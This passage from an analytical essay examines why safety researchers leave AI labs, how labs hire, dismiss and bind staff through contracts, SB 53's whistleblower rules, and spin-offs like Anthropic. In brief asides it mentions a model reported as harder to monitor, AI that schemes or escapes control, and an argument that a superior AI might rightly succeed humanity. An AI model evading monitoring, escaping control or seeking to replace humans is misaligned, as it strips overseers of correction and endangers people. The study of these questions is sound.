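Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman that November and never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement. He formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere in the company, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over Leike's role but left for Anthropic within three months.

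In Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that by late August OpenAI had lost about 14 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can). He thought they hadn't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

The 14 departures out of 30 amount to 47% in under a year. SignalFire's 67% two-year retention rate for OpenAI implies that about 18% of ordinary recruits left each year, or five or six people out of 30. So the safety staff left at more than two and a half times the usual rate, close to the three-to-one ratio in the example. The comparison is rough, since Kokotajlo had quit in protest and SignalFire's figure covers people hired in particular years. Close colleagues also tend to leave together, whatever their beliefs. Still, the gap is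 large enough that selective attrition almost certainly occurred among these staff.

OpenAI had more than a thousand employees, so 14 departures could lower the company-wide share of safety-minded staff by little more than one percentage point. If the departures changed OpenAI, it was because of who left and which meetings they had attended.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI, and in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted, he said he would "continue the superalignment mission" there. His new team would study how to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and how AI could do alignment research itself. OpenAI thus lost a leading safety researcher to Anthropic. Schneider's model predicts this kind of sorting, which makes each organisation more uniform and less like the others. Concentrating careful people at one lab makes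 AI safer if that lab leads and others copy its methods, but less safe if the greatest danger comes from the least careful lab.

OpenAI said it was integrating superalignment across its research, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). A safety researcher who works alongside the people building a model may influence it more than one who writes papers in a separate team. Kokotajlo confirmed that some former members had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board.

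Later safety teams did not last either. In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. A month earlier it had created a mission alignment team to promote its goal of AI that benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". These reorganisations left fewer senior people with the job of asking for resources for safety work. They don't prove that OpenAI was doing less of that work, because people can do the same work under another manager.

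### Did the departures change decisions?

OpenAI had largely become less cautious before the cautious people left. Kahn's half-dozen sources said that executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips while Leike was still there, and that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Most of them said the problem grew worse after the fight over Altman's job, though one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The broken promise therefore came before the departures and helped cause them.

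Sutskever's absence is a partial exception. Kahn's sources said he was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If so, his absence alone affected the team's compute allocation, even though the other members remained. But he had lost much of his influence by trying to remove Altman, so it's unclear whether he could have won those arguments had he returned.

OpenAI came out against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, in August 2024, after most of the departures. The timing is consistent with the departures having changed the company's views, but commercial interest is enough to explain its position, since Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Kokotajlo called the industry's resistance "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", which was to turn voluntary safety commitments into a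 template for law. But *TIME* had reported in June 2023, when the safety staff were still there, that OpenAI was lobbying for a weaker AI Act in the European Union.

Kokotajlo gave two reasons why a lab's staff might conclude that winning the race is good for humanity. He said that the majority shapes which views seem reasonable, and that people's incentives favour the same conclusion. Departures strengthen only the majority's influence, because an employee with millions of dollars in shares has a reason to trust the company however many worried colleagues remain.

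Better evidence would come from decisions that a particular person's objection had changed. If a safety lead had delayed two releases over failed tests, and the company released the next model after similar failures once she had left, her absence would be a good explanation. Anonymous surveys that followed the same employees before and after a wave of departures would also help, because they could separate a change in who worked at the lab from a change in what those who stayed believed. As with replaceability, sudden deaths would give a fairer test than resignations. Labs publish almost nothing about such decisions or surveys.

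Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, interpreted the departures in the opposite way. According to The Decoder, he thought that people who expect a great evil and work closely together fall into a "spiral of purity", grow more extreme, become toxic to their employer and eventually leave. On this account, the people who stayed were the moderates. The Decoder also considered the possibility that OpenAI's managers had cut the team's resources because they no longer expected superintelligence soon, but found this hard to reconcile with the views of Schulman, who took over Leike's role and believed that AGI might be only a few years away.

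Selective attrition does not seem to have quietened OpenAI for good. Two years later, in October 2026, Curi described its researchers as challenging executives and complicating the company's dealings with Washington. New recruits and alarming incidents appear to have produced at least as much dissent as the departures removed. It also helped that, as Curi noted, the labs let researchers air their opinions freely online.

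Nolan reported that several people who stayed at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's fears. Those who left and those who stayed seem to differ less in how dangerous they think AI is than in whether they can bear to keep building it. Repeated departures could therefore leave a staff that is just as frightened but more willing to keep working on it. A survey that asked only about the risk of extinction would not detect this change.

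### The case for leaving

Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Its argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI companies are creating a risk of catastrophe that they are not prepared to control.
2. Safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough.
3. Chief executives and governments are unlikely to slow it in time.
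4. Safety-minded researchers could do more good at organisations that answer to no shareholders.
5. So they should leave.

Few of the safety researchers he is trying to persuade would dispute the danger. Evan Hubinger, who confirmed Coxon's account of the staff's fears, still works at Anthropic. Bengio adds that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, but this principle alone can't determine whether a researcher should leave, because it would be a reason to stay if her departure made the lab slightly more dangerous.

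The claim about safety work is more contentious. Bengio defends it by arguing that such work sometimes conflicts with a company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The Superalignment team's struggle to get chips supports his argument. So does Benton, who wrote from experience at Anthropic that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* goes further and argues that applicants who plan to do only safety research misunderstand the labs' priorities.

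Safety work can make AI safer even if it doesn't slow the race. Goldman pointed out that researchers worried about AGI had developed some of the most effective ways to stop today's chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. But this also supports the view that safety researchers speed up the race, because a chatbot that behaves well is easier to sell. Which view is right depends on what a lab would do without its safety researchers. If it would delay its models until someone made them safe, the researchers are speeding up the race by staying, but if it would release the models anyway, they are reducing the harm. OpenAI kept releasing new models after losing nearly half its AGI safety staff in 2024, which favours the second possibility, though most of its other safety staff had stayed.

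Bengio rejects the excuses he hears for continuing, including the argument that China must not get there first and each American company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to. A week before his appeal, he had briefed the UN Security Council alongside Altman and Dario Amodei, whose speeches were very similar to his. He took this as a sign that the executives' conduct had changed little despite what they said.

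Benton thinks that engineers can build the technical means to hold AI progress at its present pace, but that the political will is missing. So is protection from antitrust law, without which companies that agreed to restrain themselves could face legal action. He doesn't expect the political will to develop while the public can't see what happens inside the labs. He joined METR for that reason, and wants to show there that independent checks are possible. He didn't ask his former colleagues to follow him.

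In Bengio's argument, the comparison with outside work varies most from person to person. His own nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that obeys safety instructions and doesn't scheme. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but that it lacked time and people. A researcher who designs new kinds of AI might do more there than in a large lab where managers refuse her requests for chips. Someone whose skill is finding faults in the newest unreleased models would have far less to test there.

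### The case for staying

The fullest published arguments for working inside a lab predate Bengio's appeal. They rest on information, resources and influence, and Bengio concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public.

An employee who stays at a lab may notice that a model has a dangerous ability months before its release and warn colleagues, or a regulator if they ignore her. But if confidentiality rules and unsold shares keep her quiet, the public doesn't benefit from what she knows. The argument for staying is also weaker now that outside evaluators at METR have begun to see inside labs without working for them. Still, Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that employees know things that evaluators can't publish.

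Resources matter most for research on large models, which few nonprofits can afford. But working at a lab doesn't guarantee access to those resources, as the case of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows. OpenAI never told the team whether the 20% of compute it had promised over four years would come in equal yearly amounts or almost entirely in the fourth year. A candidate who wants to join a lab for its compute should ask how much the team she would join received last quarter, rather than how much the company has announced.

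Influence is the hardest to measure. Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character, which an outsider could hardly do. He showed his essay about the move to the company's communications staff before publishing it, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. So employees can criticise their company, but some first consider how it will react. In 2024 Kokotajlo described a stronger pressure at OpenAI, a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI.

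People can also talk themselves into staying. Bengio admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Researchers therefore have good reason to distrust their own justifications for staying, but those justifications may still be right, and people who leave to found nonprofits can fool themselves too.

Some critics of the labs think safety researchers do harm just by working there, because their presence lends the employer legitimacy. A company with famous safety researchers looks careful to lawmakers, customers and recruits, whether or not its managers listen to those researchers. Some evidence suggests this reputation attracts recruits. Fortune suggested in May 2024 that distrust of OpenAI was helping Anthropic attract researchers. Two years later, Coxon chose Anthropic for its reputation for safety and went to work on pre-training. If Anthropic's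 safety staff helped create that reputation, they also helped recruit someone who made its models more capable.

Yet a researcher who lends a company legitimacy can also take it back. Leike's criticism of OpenAI drew millions of readers because he had led the team the company used to boast about. A safety researcher who has never worked at a lab can't embarrass the company in the same way. An insider can withdraw that legitimacy only once, and can easily waste the chance by waiting for a better occasion. Kokotajlo thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, but he regretted not leaving sooner. He had considered leaving before the board's fight with Altman in November 2023, but stayed until the following April.

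Selective attrition is an argument against Bengio's advice, since he asks the people who care most about safety to leave. Suppose his appeal raised the yearly leaving rate of safety-minded staff at the lab of 1,000 from 30% to 50%. Their share would fall to 18.3% after one year instead of 23.4%, and to 3.4% in the long run instead of 5.6%. Because the lab was already losing safety-minded staff, the appeal would lower their long-run share by only about two percentage points. It would also free 60 more experienced researchers to work elsewhere in the first year, and they could transform several small nonprofits. The tradeoff is much worse at a lab where safety-minded people had been staying, because the appeal would start the decline there. If capability researchers left at the same rate, the mix of views would change less, and the lab would have fewer people to build the next model.

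## How labs select by hiring, dismissal and contract

Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to leave the labs, but managers also choose whom to hire and dismiss. Schneider's model of how organisations become uniform includes employers' choices as well as employees'. A lab can screen applicants for agreement with its mission, dismiss people who dissent, or write contracts that make it expensive to leave or to speak out afterwards.

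### Hiring for the mission

Frontier labs openly say that they want recruits who believe in the labs' mission. In early 2025 Anthropic asked applicants to explain, without help from AI, why they wanted to work there, and told them it valued the answer highly. From 2023, OpenAI put "AGI focus" first among the core values it showed recruits. Neither company has explained how it treats gifted engineers who think the mission is a mistake.

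Interviews are a weak test of belief in a lab's mission, because candidates can find out which answers the lab likes. Suppose half of applicants share the mission, and they are as able as the rest. If 90% of them pass the interview and 50% of the others do, 64% of recruits will be believers. If the lab's shares then soar and attract so many people who want the money that only a fifth of applicants share the mission, the same interview will produce recruits of whom only 31% are believers. The problem that reportedly worries Dario Amodei, that people joined Anthropic for the money, is therefore hard to solve with better interview questions. Lower pay would deter more of the applicants who only pretend to share the mission, but the lab would also lose candidates to rivals.

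There is very little public evidence that labs have turned applicants away for their views, because labs don't publish their reasons for rejecting people and applicants seldom learn them. Experiments in other industries show that employers can reject applicants for their politics. For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* (2015), Karen Gift and Thomas Gift sent 1,200 invented CVs to employers in one liberal and one conservative American county. Applicants whose CVs linked them to the locally unpopular party got fewer replies than applicants with no political affiliation. A similar test on frontier labs would be difficult, because recruiters for senior posts know most of the real candidates.

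Whatever screening the labs do, plenty of disagreement remains among their staff. Anthropic hired Shunyu Yao, who left over its statements on China and thought most of his colleagues disliked those statements too. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition on slowing AI progress. That is roughly a tenth of the company's staff.

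### Belief, action and broken rules

Dismissals are more informative than rejections because the people involved often tell their side. An employer may dismiss someone for holding a belief, for acting on it, or for breaking a rule that applies to everyone. To tell these apart, one can ask whether the employer would also have dismissed a colleague who held the same belief but kept quiet, and whether it would have dismissed one who did the same thing for a different cause.

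| Real reason | Colleague with the same belief who did nothing | Colleague who did the same thing for a different cause |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the belief | dismissed | kept |
| Acting on the belief | kept | kept |
| Breaking a rule | kept | dismissed |

If a lab dismisses an engineer for criticising its military contract online, but would have kept her had she praised it just as publicly, it has dismissed her for acting on her belief. If it dismisses her for posting a secret document, and would have dismissed anyone who did so, her opinion of the contract did not affect the decision.

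Outsiders rarely have such colleagues to compare. They usually hear only about the people who lost their jobs, which is not enough even if every accusation is true. For example, a lab might have 100 outspoken critics and 900 other employees, and three critics and nine others might lose their jobs in a year for breaking confidentiality rules.

| | Critics who broke the rule | Critics dismissed | Others who broke the rule | Others dismissed |
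|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers are harsher on critics | 20 | 3 (15%) | 180 | 9 (5%) |
| Managers treat everyone alike | 60 | 3 (5%) | 180 | 9 (5%) |

In the first row, managers dismiss critics who break the rule three times as often as others who break it. All three dismissed critics broke the rule, but managers would have dismissed only one of them if they had treated everyone equally, so the other two lost their jobs because of their views. In the second row, managers treat everyone who breaks the rule equally, but more critics break it because their work brings them into contact with outside organisations. The number of dismissals is the same in both rows.

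Employers also have legal reasons to cite a rule when they dismiss someone and say little more. American law generally allows a private company to dismiss people for their opinions, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, restricts dismissals over political activity. A detailed accusation can also lead to a defamation suit.

### Dismissals at xAI and Google

The clearest case of dismissal over a belief comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025 it parted with Michael Druggan, a mathematician on its technical staff, after he argued on X that a superior AI might rightly succeed humanity. Musk attributed the departure to philosophical differences. Neither side published a detailed account, and no one publicly accused Druggan of leaking or careless work. But he had made his argument in front of Musk's followers, so xAI may have been punishing him for publicizing his view,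 and a colleague who privately agreed with him could still be working there.

Google's dismissals in April 2024 look much more like the enforcement of a rule. Employees occupied parts of its New York and California offices, including the office of its cloud division's chief executive. They were protesting against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week. It said it had confirmed that each of them had taken part in disrupting colleagues' work, but the organisers said some of those dismissed had only been bystanders. Dismissed employees filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, alleging that Google had punished a legally protected protest.

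Most employers would dismiss somebody who refused to leave an executive's office, whatever the cause. But if the organisers are right that Google also dismissed bystanders, it dismissed some people for their associations rather than their conduct. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also told staff that week not to use the company as a personal platform or to debate politics there, which restricts much more than physical disruption.

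Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 is harder to classify, because Google says she resigned and she says Google fired her. She and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. A manager told Gebru to withdraw a paper or remove the names of Google's staff from it. The paper described the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and their tendency to repeat prejudices. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email sharply criticizing how Google treated women and minorities. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately and that parts of the email were inappropriate for a manager.

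Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said Gebru had submitted the paper for review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks before, and that it ignored relevant research. The best evidence against this explanation is the account of Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, who said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to a stricter standard than others and ordered its withdrawal because of its message. That doesn't settle why Google ended her employment so suddenly, because her email and ultimatum came after that order.

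Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. She had protested against Gebru's treatment and, according to press reports, had used a program to search her own messages for evidence of it. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Both accounts could be true, because she may have broken a rule that Google enforces against everyone, but only because she was defending Gebru.

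### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. He gave a different account in an interview that June. He said he had written in a memo that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign agents from stealing its models, and had shared the memo with some board members after a security incident. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this, and later told him that the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again.

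The alleged leak was a document on preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the time. OpenAI replied that it appreciated his security concerns but that they had not led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for sending the document to outsiders, and punished him more heavily because of the memo. This fits the first row of the table about critics, where someone did break a rule but the penalty depends on who broke it. Only OpenAI can say whether other staff sent similar documents to outsiders and kept their jobs.

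OpenAI faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her objections. The paper points out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI would have trouble disproving it for the same reason.

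### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

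All three had been outspoken. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) quotes a post from 10 September in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. A day later Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang coined the term "pacing", which the July petition then popularised.

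The three published their reply on 8 October, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in separate posts. Their accounts differ a good deal:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. Talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
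- **Wang** said that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. The messages appeared mixed with her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied being the source of a September press report that OpenAI's newest model was harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues argued that the leak had damaged their own work.

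OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a memo to staff, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismissed people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

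OpenAI's explanation shifted slightly during the week. The Straits Times reported that its first account included work involving an outside evaluator. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct without linking it to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI has given no specifics to either outlet.

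OpenAI probably didn't dismiss the three simply for fearing AI or wanting it to slow down. Hundreds of its employees, including its chief scientist, had signed the petition in July and kept their jobs. It is much harder to judge whether the researchers broke a clear rule. Korbak and colleagues admit that OpenAI was still writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on. When a rule is that unclear, managers must decide what counts as a violation, and their opinion of the person can easily affect the decision. Wang's case depends less on interpretation, since the IT department's records should show whether she asked it to remove her access, though not what else OpenAI thinks she did.

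The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

### OpenAI's former exit contracts

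A lab has less need to dismiss critics if their contracts keep them quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to accept a non-disparagement agreement. It would have barred even criticism based on facts that were already public, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain.

OpenAI threatened leavers' vested shares and could also exclude them from the occasional sales where staff could sell their shares for cash. Some people had only seven days to sign the agreement. William Saunders, who resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that leavers also had to promise not to "tell anybody that you'd signed this agreement", according to the San Francisco Public Press.

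The secrecy affected outsiders as well as the people who signed. Suppose ten researchers leave a lab, five of them are alarmed by what they saw, and four of those five sign the contract. The public then hears a warning from one researcher and nothing from the other nine. People who know the contract exists can discount that silence, but those who don't will reasonably conclude that the other nine had no serious complaint.

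When Altman apologised for the terms, he said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. That may well be true, but the threat could have worked without being carried out. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that OpenAI also dropped the terms from future contracts, but did not release former employees from mutual promises. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that the company's confidentiality agreements were illegal. The commission has not announced any result.

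Labs still use ordinary confidentiality agreements, with good reason, because a company that spends billions of dollars on training methods can't let every departing employee publish them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for an exception in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared came from activities that were still legal.

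### What California's SB 53 protects

California partly filled that gap with SB 53, its transparency law for frontier labs, which took effect in January 2026. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may report a violation of the law, and violations now include a large lab making misleading statements about its safety practices or failing to report a serious incident. Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks this smaller group probably includes most people who work on safety, but a court may have to decide.

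This part of the law applies only when a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also come from a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. It would not protect a researcher who expected a model to kill 40 people, or one who expected a much larger cyberattack that a person had ordered. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a serious danger to even one person.

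The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators narrowed the protections in the last weeks before they passed the bill. Earlier drafts covered contractors, advisers and board members. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the change, saying that if too many people were protected, some would abuse the protection and expose trade secrets. His concern is reasonable, but contractors do much of the labs' safety testing, so the law leaves out people well placed to notice a danger.

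SB 53 also restricts protection to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large labs must provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. The law doesn't cover telling a newspaper, posting on X or confiding in an outside evaluator, so Korbak's conversations with METR would seem to fall outside it, however serious their subject. Balesni has a better argument that the law covers the discussions he says he had with board members and senior executives, if they concerned a specific danger large enough to qualify.

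If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have, but the court has to decide, and it can demand records of how the lab treated other people who broke the same rule. The state's own penalty is far weaker. It can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

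The law would not stop every version of OpenAI's old exit terms from returning. It bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but the San Francisco Public Press notes that it does not mention cancelling shares. A lab could perhaps still tie shares to a promise not to criticise it in public. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to pass stronger protection nationwide.

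### Do dismissals silence colleagues or provoke them?

A dismissal makes speaking out look riskier to the colleagues who remain. Suppose an engineer holds $4 million in unvested shares and thinks that criticising her lab carries a 1% risk of losing her job. Her expected loss is $40,000. If a colleague's dismissal raises her estimate to 5%, her expected loss rises to $200,000, and she may keep quiet even though nobody has threatened her. The effect is stronger when she doesn't know why the lab dismissed the colleague, because she then has to avoid everything that might have been the reason. Wang made this point when she warned former colleagues that they could be next, "without being told why".

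People who report wrongdoing often suffer for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Among the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Those are the employees' own allegations, but colleagues who believe them have good reason to stay quiet. Mitchell later recalled being "so terrified that I was never going to get a job in tech again".

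Yet Gebru's departure provoked far more protest than her paper had. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, and Pichai apologised that some staff had come to doubt their place at the company. At least two engineers resigned over her departure. Samy Bengio, the senior research manager Gebru had reported to, left in April 2021, two months after Google dismissed Mitchell. The conflict also brought the paper many more readers.

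Google staff continued to protest after the Nimbus dismissals, but in a safer way. The next month, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed an internal letter asking the company to end its military contracts, rather than occupying an office. The dismissals may have taught staff which forms of protest Google would tolerate without changing their opinion of its customers. Google kept the Nimbus contract.

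The evidence on OpenAI is mostly testimony from people with a stake in the matter. Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but Korbak et al. had left the company and wanted to show that it had harmed its own safety work. Some of the fear may also be older, since Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. Curi interpreted the October dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent, though the company has never described them that way.

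Dissent at OpenAI certainly didn't stop. By late November, many employees there and at Anthropic thought their strongest models were too dangerous to release, but the public learned this mainly from unnamed sources, whereas in September Balesni and others had posted their fears under their own names. This change would be expected if the dismissals had frightened people, but staff who discuss a secret model have good reason to stay anonymous even at a lab that has never dismissed anyone.

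## Leaving to found or join a new organisation

Researchers who lose an argument at a lab can join a rival, or they can start their own organisation and run it the way they think is right. A spin-off is a new organisation whose founders left an existing one in the same field. The most important one in AI is Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

### Why disagreements produce new companies

Economists used to explain spin-offs in three ways: an employee hides a valuable discovery from the employer, the employer has little use for the discovery, or employees learn the trade and start their own companies. *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2010) found another reason in the histories of leading car, semiconductor and laser companies. Senior people disagreed about what their company should do, lost the argument, and left to try their own idea. For example,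 the laser maker Spectra-Physics decided against making a much smaller version of its scanner laser. A manager who had worked on the project left and co-founded Uniphase, whose work led to hand-held scanners. Fairchild Semiconductor began when eight people left another company in 1957, and it later lost staff to 24 spin-offs, including Intel and AMD.

In Klepper and Thompson's model, each manager has an estimate of the best strategy, and the company adopts a weighted average of the estimates, with more weight for influential people. A manager leaves when

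(θ − x)² ≥ k

where

- *θ* is the strategy the manager thinks best;
- *x* is the strategy the company adopts;
- *k* is the cost of starting a new company.

The model squares the gap because it assumes small mistakes in strategy cost little and large ones cost a great deal. Suppose five managers must decide what share of a lab's compute to spend on safety research. Four favour 10%, while Nadia favours 40%. She thinks the lab's loss, in millions of dollars, equals the square of the gap in percentage points between its choice and hers.

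| Nadia's weight in the decision | Share the lab adopts | Loss, in her view | Cost of a new company | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | $576 million | $400 million | leaves |
| 40% | 22% | $324 million | $400 million | stays |
| 20% | 16% | $576 million | $700 million | stays |

A lab can therefore keep a dissenter by giving her more influence, even if she still loses the argument. When investors are eager to fund new labs, *k* falls, and smaller disagreements are enough to make people leave.

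Klepper and Thompson found that spin-offs did better than most other new companies, but this doesn't show that AI dissenters are usually right. In their model, the person who leaves has better information, so the success of spin-offs is, as they admit, "virtually built into the model". They also drew their case studies from prominent spin-offs, which leaves out most dissenters whose ideas failed.

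The managers in the model all want to maximise the company's value and disagree only about how to do it. They would come to agree if they could judge the quality of each other's evidence. Researchers who differ over how much risk to impose on the public could share all their evidence and still disagree, so a dispute over values may be harder to settle inside a company than a technical one.

People also leave to continue work their employer is giving up. In *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, Thompson and Chen describe many spin-offs whose founders wanted to keep working on an old idea. A researcher who joined a lab for its original mission may likewise see leaving as a way to continue that mission.

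### What people take with them

Much of the training know-how that founders take with them is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully write down, so it spreads mainly when people work together.

The best evidence of how much knowledge one group of researchers can spread comes from chemistry. After 1933 the Nazis drove Jewish scientists out of German universities, and some of the chemists went to the United States. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares American inventors' patents in the émigrés' research fields with their patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow in America anyway, so the paper also bases its analysis on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and still finds a substantial increase.

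NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) reports that established American inventors in these fields did not patent more than before. The growth in patenting came from newcomers to the fields, most of whom had never held a patent. Americans who collaborated with émigré professors began to patent much more in the 1940s and were still unusually productive in the 1950s.

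If AI labs work the same way, a spin-off's founders matter less for their own research than for the people they attract and train. But the émigrés brought their knowledge across an ocean, while Anthropic's founders stayed in San Francisco, where much of what they knew would have spread anyway. Their former colleagues at OpenAI also still knew how to train large models. The departure therefore mostly duplicated knowledge rather than moving it, and left two organisations able to build such models instead of one.

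### Why Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said the group had believed more strongly than most people there that models would keep getting better with more compute, and that compute alone would not give a model good values. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said OpenAI's leaders had broadly accepted the belief about models improving with compute but had not seemed serious about building the technology safely.

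Amodei has since emphasised trust more. The Decoder reports that he said he left because he doubted the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026).

Interviews with current and former staff of both companies suggest that personal quarrels mattered too. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article that To Vima republished, Amodei fought to keep Greg Brockman away from the language models and was angry when Brockman and Altman left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. He had also considered quitting years earlier, when Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason.

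When Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In Klepper and Thompson's terms, he was asking for more weight in the company's decisions. The demand doesn't show whether he wanted power to make AI safe or simply wanted power. In a more informative memo from his last weeks, he contrasted companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good, and thought the ideal was one-quarter the first kind and three-quarters the second. He evidently had a different sort of organisation in mind, as well as a grievance. His beliefs about safety were probably decisive, but without the quarrels he might have stayed to argue for them.

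### What Anthropic changed at other labs

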